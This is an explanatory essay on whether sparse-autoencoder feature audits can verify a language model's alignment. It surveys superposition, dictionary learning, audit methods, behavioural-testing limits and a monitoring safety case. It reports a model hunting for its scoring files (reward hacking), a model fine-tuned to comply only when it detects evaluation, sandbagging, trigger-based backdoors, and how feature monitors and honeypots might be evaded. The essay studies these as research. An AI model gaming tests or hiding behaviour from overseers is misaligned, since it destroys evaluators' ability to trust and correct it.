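# Can Auditing a Model's Features Verify Its Alignment? The Assumptions and the Limits

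## Features and how auditors extract them

A feature audit examines a neural network's internal activity for signs that the network is misaligned, meaning roughly that it pursues aims its developers would reject. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. Developers choose a language model's architecture and training data, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's behavior, and nobody knows in advance what any one of those numbers will do. Auditors therefore need to divide the network into parts that a person can understand. In most feature audits so far, those parts have been directions in the network's internal activity, which auditors have extracted with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder.

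### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. For each token, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, which later layers take as input. In the mid-sized open models that Wu and Che (2026) studied in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, an activation has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. Activations carry a great deal of information about the text and what the model will do next. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people cannot understand activations as raw numbers.

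An auditor might start by examining the numbers one at a time. In some layers each number is the output of a single unit, called a neuron, and a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard examples: a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one is active, an auditor learns very little about which of its causes is present.

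Researchers again dispute how far this holds for current models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and use them to detect harmful text and find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire makes a stronger claim. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the result, reports that some OpenAI staff were rapturous, while many interpretability researchers responded more coolly. If Cammarata is right, auditors may come to need the methods described below less than they thought, but the published audits mostly rely on them.

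A direction in activation space is a fixed mixture of the activation's entries, with a set amount of each. The classic evidence that directions carry meaning comes from word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalize this. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … To measure how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

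A feature is a property that the model represents internally, usually taken to be a direction. Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions but did not commit to any, and the field still has no agreed definition.

### Five features in two dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more than d features in such a space by using overlapping directions, which they call superposition. Finding the features would be fairly easy if a layer held at most d of them.

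Their test network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then approximates the original list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias b is a constant learned for each feature. In one example, x has five features and h has two dimensions. When the features are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important ones, at right angles, and drops the other three. When the five are equally important and each is active on only 5% of inputs, it keeps all of them, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

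Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.31. So when one feature is fully active, each of its neighbours reads 0.31 even if it is inactive. The two directions on the far side have a cosine of −0.81 with the active feature. Here is the arithmetic for two cases, using vectors of length one, before the bias and ReLU.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
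|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the network can remove the false readings. The ReLU removes the negative ones, a slightly negative bias cancels the readings of 0.31, and the network lengthens its vectors a little to make up for what the bias subtracts from the true reading. This fails when features 1 and 3 are active together, because their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2. Feature 2 then gives the strongest reading even though it is absent.

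Superposition helps the network only because such collisions are rare. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more of the five are active together on about 2% of inputs. When each is active on 50%, that rises to about 81%, and the network does better if it drops some features altogether. In a space with thousands of dimensions, far more directions fit at nearly right angles, so the leakage between any two of them can be much smaller than in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspect that language models use this on a large scale, but they also wrote that it is very unclear what generalises from toy networks to real ones. Cammarata now denies that superposition caused the polysemantic neurons in early models.

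Older statistical methods for finding structure in data, such as principal component analysis, return at most as many directions as the data has dimensions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as the main reason interpretability researchers moved to methods that can return more.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the activation from that list. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the common form of an SAE.

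The encoder first turns an activation h, with d entries, into a code z = f(h) with m entries, where m is usually much larger than d. In the simplest version, f is one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, so many entries of the code are exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = b + Dz. The columns of the matrix D, together called the dictionary, are directions in activation space, and the code specifies how much of each direction to add. A single entry of the code is called a latent, a word that Sharkey and colleagues prefer to "feature" because people already use "feature" for several different ideas. Using "latent" also avoids assuming that the model itself has what the SAE has learned.

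Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large collection of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Ω(z)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. Ω(z) is a penalty that grows as more of the code is in use, and λ weights this penalty against the error. In the classic version, the penalty is the sum of the code's entries. Some newer designs drop it and keep only the k largest entries. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

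This formula rewards compact reconstruction and doesn't refer to the model's own concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues are explicit that recovering any particular underlying structure needs separate evidence. For example, suppose a model has one direction for French and another, at right angles, for legal language, and the SAE's training text is full of French contracts. If the SAE has a latent for each direction, a French contract produces two entries of size 1, for a penalty of 2. If it has a single merged latent pointing halfway between them, the contract produces one entry of size 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as good. The loss therefore favours a "French contract" latent even though the model, by assumption, has no such unit.

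The formula also leaves out how the activations affect the model's output. Training uses only the activations themselves, so a latent could in principle reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues point this out, and add that effects on the output can serve as an independent check on the latents because training doesn't use them.

### The steps of an audit

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network in three steps: decomposition, description, and validation. A feature audit follows the same order but adds a step in the middle, where somebody decides what looks suspicious.

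The auditor first trains the dictionary, usually on one layer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o and a dictionary of 2.1 million latents.

Auditors then label each latent. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages that activate the latent most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. Wu and Che treat every description as a hypothesis, which is sensible because the labels are often wrong or too broad.

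Nobody can study two million latents by hand, so auditors have to choose which ones to examine. Anthropic started from a list of worrying concepts, including deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating) and awareness of being under evaluation, and looked for latents that separate texts with the concept from matched texts without it. OpenAI's researchers compare models instead. Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad advice about car maintenance, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ranked all the latents by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning and kept the top 1,000. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the 200 latents with the largest rises and the 200 with the largest falls in each domain, then selects among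 them by label, favoring themes such as toxic content, manipulation and mockery.

Comparison is a powerful filter, but it has several requirements. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that needs a model from before and after a problematic fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also assume that the bad behaviour is already known and that they have prompts that elicit it. Comparison is therefore much better suited to investigating a known fault than to searching for an unknown one.

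The auditor then checks when the chosen latents are active. Anthropic sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged any on which a latent's peak activity fell in the top 1% relative to a reference set. An automated pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those with an innocent explanation, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceptive character. Staff then read the most concerning of the rest. In one of them, the model searched a file system for the files that would determine its score and found them, and a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.

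Finally, auditors intervene on a latent to test whether it influences behaviour. To steer, the auditor adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation and lets the model continue its computation. To ablate, the auditor subtracts the latent's contribution. If the auditor replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, the replacement also deletes whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and the model may behave differently for that reason alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues' remedy is to keep the original activation and add only the change: h′ = h + D(z′ − z), where z′ is the edited code.

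Wang and colleagues steered with each of their 1,000 candidate features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They interpreted the features only after this selection, which shows that interpretation doesn't have to come before steering. Steering the original GPT-4o with one of the ten, which they named "toxic persona", made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

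The checks are easiest to follow on a latent from Bricken and colleagues that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text and 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, rising to 98% where it is strongly active. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Setting it to its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers shifted the output toward Arabic script. The latent misses some Arabic, such as instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent is active instead. Bricken and colleagues chose this example because Arabic characters occupy known blocks of the Unicode standard, so a simple program can score any text for Arabic script, whereas no program can score a text for deceptive intent in the same way.

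For that reason, researchers also test audits on models they have deliberately trained to have a known fault. They call these "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to widely studied species such as fruit flies and mice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them by combining 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, with two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The auditor in their tests is a language model, and one of the tools available to it lists the latents most active on 50 generic prompts.

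### What an audit is supposed to show

For an auditor's purposes, a model is aligned if it does not pursue aims its developers would reject, including when nobody is observing it. This is narrower than good behaviour, since a wrong answer does not count as misalignment if the model gives it only because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Alignment in this sense is also harder to measure than the behaviour experimenters usually score. Wang and colleagues score models on their answers to 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it reveals a malicious wish to hurt or dominate people, or if it encourages something illegal or unethical. A misaligned model could get a perfect score on those prompts if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

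People may have different goals when they use a feature audit to learn about alignment. The most modest is to find a fault. The audit then needs only one lead that proves correct when someone investigates it, as in the search for the scoring files, and a dictionary that misses most of what the model represents can still supply one.

Gathering evidence that a model has no fault requires more than gathering evidence that it has one. An audit that finds nothing is evidence of alignment only to the extent that it would probably have found something in a misaligned model. The auditor therefore needs to know the audit's detection rate, which is the share of misaligned models it flags, for models and faults similar to those being audited. An imperfect dictionary is acceptable here too, provided someone has measured how well the whole procedure works.

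To verify that a model has no faults, auditors must rule them out on every possible input, including inputs they haven't tried. A single relevant feature missing from the dictionary is enough to invalidate the verification. Similarly, running a program many times without a crash does not prove that it cannot crash.

Developers now mostly prioritise finding faults in models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. In the year before the update, the team moved towards catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

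## The argument that a feature audit could show a model is aligned

Verification is still appealing despite this shift in priorities, because no amount of behavioural testing can distinguish a model that hides a fault during testing from one that never had it. An auditor who could read the model's features might be able to tell them apart.

### What behavioural tests leave open

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governance instruments such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. However, the evidence developers can supply is mostly behavioural test results. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure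 of the evidence does not support the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, a developer who concludes that a model has no hidden aims because it passed 10,000 honesty tests has made a fragile claim, even if the claim is true.

Seth and Sankarapu still think behavioural tests are useful. Tests can show that a model has some capability, because the model only has to display it once, and they can put reasonable bounds on bias. But they are not enough to show that something hidden is absent. Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators can certify aircraft and medical devices after a finite number of tests because engineers understand comparatively well how those products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. An aircraft wing also doesn't behave differently because it is being inspected, whereas a model might.

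*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem formally. A model takes action a with probability π(a | h, z), where h is the interaction so far and z is anything the model can observe that correlates with being in a test, such as the style of the prompts. A test suite covers a finite set of interactions. If two models have the same π on all of those interactions but different ones elsewhere, every possible set of test results is equally likely for both. No rule for interpreting the results can then distinguish the models, and running the same suite for longer doesn't help.

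The proof is only a few lines long because the theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists. How much the theorem matters depends on whether training could plausibly produce the bad one. Santos-Grueiro shows that it is at least easy to make one on purpose. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning turned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, into one that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when an equivalent prompt did not. This is not evidence that models become like this without being deliberately trained to.

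The same framework gives a reason to make tests realistic. Let V be the largest difference, over all kinds of behaviour, between how often a model does something in tests and how often it does it in deployment. Let I be the information that z carries about which of the two settings the model is in, measured in nats (the unit one gets from natural logarithms). Santos-Grueiro derives

V ≤ √(2I)

Suppose the model's only cue points to the right setting 55% of the time, both in tests and in deployment. If the two settings are equally common, the cue carries about 0.005 nats of information about the setting, and V is at most 0.10. No behaviour can then be more than ten percentage points more common in deployment than in tests, which is a useful guarantee for rudeness but a poor one for sabotage.

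Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies a model that misbehaves only on inputs with a certain trigger, which is rare in tests and common in deployment. If a fraction ε of test inputs contain the trigger, a tester who draws inputs at random needs at least ln(1/η)/ε of them to meet it with probability 1 − η. For a trigger in one test input out of 100,000, a 95% chance takes about 300,000 tests. A tester who runs 10,000 has roughly a 90% chance of never seeing it. Srivastava also bounds the error in the tester's estimate of deployment risk. In the worst case, the average error after m tests is at least

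(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

where δ is the share of deployment inputs with the trigger and L is the extra harm that the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. If half of deployment inputs contain the trigger and L is 1, then 10,000 tests leave an error of at least 0.11 on that scale.

Srivastava then gives the evaluator a probe, a detector that reads the trigger from the model's internals. The number of samples needed no longer depends on how rare the trigger is in tests. The theorem supports looking inside the model, but it gives the evaluator two large advantages: access to samples from deployment, which the behavioural tester lacks, and a probe of known quality γ. The required number of samples grows as 1/γ², so a very weak probe needs a very large number of them. For a real model and an unknown fault, nobody knows γ, and finding it is most of the difficulty of auditing.

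### The case for looking inside

The best-known case for looking inside a model comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers are of some use, he argues, but obviously unreliable. He wants a kind of brain scan that would have a high probability of finding many sorts of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan the model, treat what they find and scan again, as doctors do with an MRI.

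Amodei argues that a scan of a model's internals can provide evidence independent of training. Training rewards a model for its outputs, so it may teach the model to look aligned without being so. If developers never reward the model for how its internals look, the scan can work like a test set in machine learning, which is data that researchers keep out of training so that the score on it stays reliable. Amodei therefore says developers should be very hesitant to train on features or circuits directly, and should avoid using the scan too often to decide how to change the training, because each use leaks a little information. Independence does not make the scan accurate, but it would make even a mediocre scan worth having, since the scan would often fail for different reasons than behavioural tests do.

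Amodei did not think the scan existed yet. He wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reach the "MRI" stage within five to ten years. Neel Nanda, who once held a similar view, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that looking inside a model has problems as fundamental as those of behavioural tests.

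Seth and Sankarapu take a position between these two. They think internal evidence is necessary for claims about hidden objectives, but not yet mature enough to establish them. They write that the strongest objection to their own proposal is that it might replace fragile claims based on behaviour with fragile claims based on internals, which would look more scientific without being better supported. They respond by asking for agreement between separate kinds of evidence: a linear probe for one property, an experiment that tests whether disabling components changes the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. None of these requires a list of everything the model represents.

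### Enumerating the features

In the last part of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues say they would like confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains that this is an unusual goal in machine learning because researchers normally measure average performance over some distribution of inputs, whereas "never" covers the worst case. Olah suggests that it may be enough to rule out "deliberate" failures, but admits that it's very unclear how to define them.

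The proposal is to enumerate features instead of inputs. A hundred features that can each be on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations, which nobody could test. But there are only 100 features and 4,950 pairs, and the weights that connect them are the same for every input. An auditor who understood each feature and each connection could therefore draw conclusions about inputs nobody had tried, though effects that depend on many features at once would take more work. Elhage and colleagues describe this as having a universal quantifier over the basic units of the network's computation, meaning one could make statements of the form "for all features, …". They also hoped it would help with "unknown unknowns", since a complete list would include concepts the auditor had not thought to look for.

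Superposition is the main obstacle to such an audit. If a network had no superposition and its features lined up with its neurons, the auditor could check the neurons one by one. When feature directions overlap, the auditor cannot even find one feature, subtract its direction and then look for the next, because the subtraction also removes part of the other features. Elhage and colleagues considered describing the model only on a narrow range of text, where the active features may not overlap much. They rejected this for safety purposes because a claim that a model "never" does something has to hold on every kind of text.

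This hope was later called "enumerative safety". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of the method to language models, describes it as the "ambitious dream" of explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that the model will not do something dangerous such as deceive. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says it depends on solving both superposition and the problem of scale.

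### Three claims an audit might support

Even with a perfect list of the model's features, an auditor would have to decide what to conclude from it. The literature contains three possible conclusions, and the more realistic ones are weaker.

The boldest claim is that the model has no deception feature. This would be easy to check against a complete list of features, but Elhage and colleagues reject the claim in a footnote. A model that represents the world has to represent the unpleasant things in it. Without some representation of deceit, it could hardly explain the plot of *Othello* or warn a user about a phishing email. Researchers at Anthropic later found features for deception and power seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet that influenced its outputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which describes them, cautions that their mere existence should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models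 are. If an audit of a capable model found no deception feature, the most likely explanation would be that the dictionary was incomplete.

In the same footnote, Elhage and colleagues suggest a subtler claim, that the deception features take no part in certain circuits. In Amodei's example of a circuit, a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model's "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". An auditor might hope to show that no feature for deceiving the user feeds into the circuit the model uses to write a report on its own work.

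Elhage and colleagues call the circuits X, Y and Z without specifying which circuits they are. Choosing them is difficult. A model that checks emails for fraud must use its deception features to write its answer, so the auditor needs a way to distinguish thinking about someone else's deceit from planning to deceive. The auditor also has to decide how much a feature must affect a circuit to count as part of it, because when directions overlap, a feature can slightly affect many later computations that have nothing to do with it. Before any of this, the auditor has to find the circuits. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had traced only a small number by hand, out of what he expects are millions.

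The most modest claim is that harmful reasoning cannot occur without activating at least one monitored feature. The auditor then doesn't need to describe the whole model. It may have deception features, and they may be connected to anything, as long as monitoring detects when the model uses them to plan something harmful. This supports a more modest conclusion than that the model is aligned, namely that it could not act on bad aims without someone noticing.

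### A worked safety case

Roger Grosse of Anthropic, who also co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out the monitoring claim in the most detail, in a 2024 document that sketches three possible safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Grosse imagines a future model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. It might also be able to commit sabotage by acting across many separate interactions to harm the organisation that uses it, hiding its abilities or motives until deployment, or undermining the systems that oversee it. He writes in the voice of the model's developers and uses only hypothetical evidence, assuming that the experiments turn out well in order to see what they would then prove.

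The developers first train dictionaries on every layer of the model. They list human concepts relevant to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and look for latents that match. A weaker model, which has shown no sign of being able to sabotage anything, labels the latents. The developers also look for latents that activate when they instruct or steer the model to be misaligned. Then they examine the candidates by hand and sort them into two groups. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, are probably harmless if they activate occasionally but may point to a problem if they activate often. Features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should activate so rarely in innocent situations that a single activation justifies ending the session.

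When a feature of moderate concern becomes active, the monitoring system flags it to the user and, with the user's permission, logs the context. When a feature of high concern becomes active, the system ends the session and, where privacy agreements allow, researchers study the transcript. If this happens more than a few times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. They also promise never to use the features in training, for much the same reason Amodei gives.

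In another part of the sketch, the developers use features to repair the behavioural tests. They run each test with two introductions, one stating that this is an unmonitored conversation with a real person and the other that it is a pre-deployment test. They then steer "truth features", directions that seem to track whether the model treats a statement as true, so that the model behaves as if it believed the introduction. In Santos-Grueiro's terms, this gives the developers control of z. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests should score higher when it treats the test as deployment. In the imagined results, the scores don't rise, and the model ignores every "honeypot", a staged opportunity to misbehave, even when it appears to treat the conversation as unmonitored.

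This is an elegant use of a dictionary because it needs only one or a few good features and directly addresses the reason behavioural tests fail. However, Grosse points out that steering may push the activations into a highly unusual state, so that the model detects something odd or behaves differently from normal. The direction also has to be close enough to "the model believes this", and researchers may not be able to find one that is.

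The developers test the alarms by training three model organisms, chosen to represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. In the imagined results, some features of concern are active every time an organism misbehaves and inactive in situations the developers believe are benign. Deactivating these features stops the misbehaviour, which suggests that they help cause it. If later training changes what the features mean, the developers can't rely on a dictionary from the pretrained model and have to repeat the whole procedure on each organism, without using any information about how they trained it. Grosse adds a separate experiment to check for missing features.

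Finally, a red team builds a model that misbehaves in some specific context and tries to get it past a blue team's audit. The red team knows the blue team's procedure but not the particular features. It may build the model however it likes, as long as it can explain how such a fault could plausibly arise in real training. Without that rule, the red team could hard-wire a reaction to one exact sequence of words, which the blue team would have almost no chance of finding. In the sketch, the blue team catches every model.

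Grosse thinks none of the three sketches fully succeeds. This one depends heavily on the red-team game, and it isn't clear what counts as winning. If the blue team loses a round, improves its procedure and wins all the later rounds, it may have become good at auditing in general, or only at auditing the sort of model that red teams build. The plausibility rule is also open to interpretation and could favour either side. If labelling the subtlest features requires a strong model, that model may itself be capable of sabotage, and somebody has to audit it first. A feature for harmful plans may also be active when the model is only writing about a fictional villain.

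The sketch explicitly does not assume the "ontological reality" of the features. The developers claim only that harmful reasoning activates the detectors they built from their dictionary of directions, not that the model really reasons with those directions. Grosse thinks the stronger claim would be hard to demonstrate. But he concedes that how well the method works in practice probably depends on how well a consistent set of directions or circuits explains the model's reasoning, which nobody knows.

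### The premises

The general argument that a clean audit shows alignment needs six premises:

1. Definite set: the model has a definite set of features, so that there is something for the dictionary to be a list of.
2. Completeness: nothing relevant to alignment is missing from the dictionary.
3. Faithfulness: the latents correspond to what the model actually computes with.
4. Naming and selection: the auditors describe the latents correctly and pick out the ones that matter for alignment.
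5. Visibility: if the model were misaligned, this would show in which features it has, how they connect or when they are active.
6. Carry-over: what the auditors establish on the models and inputs they examine also holds in deployment.

If all six premises are true and the audit finds no sign of misalignment, the model is aligned. The three claims depend on the premises to different degrees.

| Premise | "There is no deception feature" | "Deception features take no part in certain circuits" | "Harmful reasoning activates a monitored feature" |
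|---|---|---|---|
| Definite set | Needed | Needed, for circuits as well as features | Not assumed, but probably has to hold roughly |
| Completeness | Every feature related to deceit | Those features and all their relevant connections | Enough that every kind of harmful reasoning sets off some alarm |
| Faithfulness | Needed | Needed in full, since the claim is about computation | A reliable correlation is enough for monitoring; steering needs a causal effect |
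| Naming and selection | No deception feature may go unrecognised | The same, and the auditors must choose the right circuits | The monitored features must be the right ones; other labels may be wrong |
| Visibility | Deceiving must require a deception feature | Deceiving must run through the chosen circuits | Harmful reasoning must look different from innocent reasoning |
| Carry-over | Mostly follows from the other premises | Mostly follows from the other premises | Needed in full |

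The claims about which features exist and how they connect are claims about the model's weights, which are the same in deployment as in the audit unless someone retrains the model. If the other premises hold, concluding that these claims also hold in deployment therefore requires little further assumption. But those other premises are very strong. The auditors learn the dictionary from a sample of activations, and it has to be complete even for inputs that look nothing like those that produced the sample.

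The monitoring claim depends much less on the dictionary and correspondingly more on carry-over. The features must keep their meaning through long contexts in which the model may develop new ways of representing its situation. The alarms must also respond to misalignment that arises on its own, although developers have only been able to test them on misalignment that someone introduced. Grosse lists both as limitations of the sketch, and both would remain even if the blue team won every game.

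## Whether a model has one definite set of features

An auditor can check every feature of a model only if the model has a definite set of features. Sparse autoencoders don't converge on a single list of features, and researchers disagree about whether one exists. An audit may not need such a list, however.

### Three meanings of "feature"

"Feature" can mean a human concept, such as deceit or the month of August, or a direction in activation space. It can also mean a variable in the model's computation, which is a quantity the model calculates at one step and uses at a later one. Feature audits are most convincing if all three coincide, because then an auditor who finds a direction for deceit has also found the variable the model uses when it deceives.

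*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models arrange the months in a circle, in calendar order. The paper tested two of these models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as what month comes four months after January. Overwriting the starting month's position on the circle in an early layer changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. This result is consistent with the models adding months by moving around the circle, as one does with the hours on a clock face, but does not establish that they do.

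*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B instead adds months with the base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converts the result back to a position on the circle in its late layers. To find the month six months after August, it in effect computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that researchers had expected the model to add months on the dedicated circle.

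The result from Engels and colleagues can still be right. If the model reads the starting month from the circle, changing the position on the circle changes the sum, wherever the model does the adding. But a list of this model's concepts would include August, a list of its directions would include a set of axes for the circle, and a list of its variables would include the number 14. Having the circle also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. The much weaker GPT-2 has one too, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 10 of 144 month questions correctly.

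### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether training an SAE twice on the same data produces the same list of directions. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights, differed.

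Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Larger dictionaries generally overlapped less, which complicates the obvious response to a missing feature, training a larger dictionary.

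Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often foreign words. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, on average about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

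Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 and got a more encouraging result. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. This unstable tenth responded mostly to things like word fragments, punctuation and capital letters, and deleting it had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions. This should only partly reassure an auditor, because a latent for a rare kind of sabotage would also have little effect on average predictions.

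Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of one run rarely match those of another one by one, but the two groups span nearly the same region of activation space. Many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, so two SAEs can describe it with different latents. In a synthetic test with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

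Some of the difference between runs probably comes from how their dictionaries divide up a region that both have found, but it is unclear how much. The unstable latents span a region whose effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, so two dictionaries could both find this region and still differ greatly within it.

### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the dictionary size instead of the seed. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had already seen latents split as dictionaries grow. In a larger SAE, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

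Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Comparing an SAE of 1,536 latents with one of 768, they found 657 latents in the larger SAE that had no close counterpart in the smaller, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information, not just described it more coarsely.

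Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several smaller-SAE latents at once, as expected if the sparsity penalty favors merging. To look for the parts, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It rebuilds each direction from about four entries of a much smaller dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

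These parts may not be the basic units either. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it reconstructed, so the breakdown leaves out much of "Einstein". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that users should choose one that suits their task. They studied only two fairly small models and are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

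Clean splitting mostly just makes an audit take longer. A small dictionary might have one latent for deception where a larger one has a dozen, each for a different kind. If the auditor recognises all twelve, the audit still covers everything the single latent did.

### How a "deception" latent can miss a kind of deception

Features often do not split cleanly into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined an SAE latent in the small open model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A second latent, specific to "short", was active instead. Its direction included a small component of "starts with S", and the latent was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of "starts with S" as the general latent usually did.

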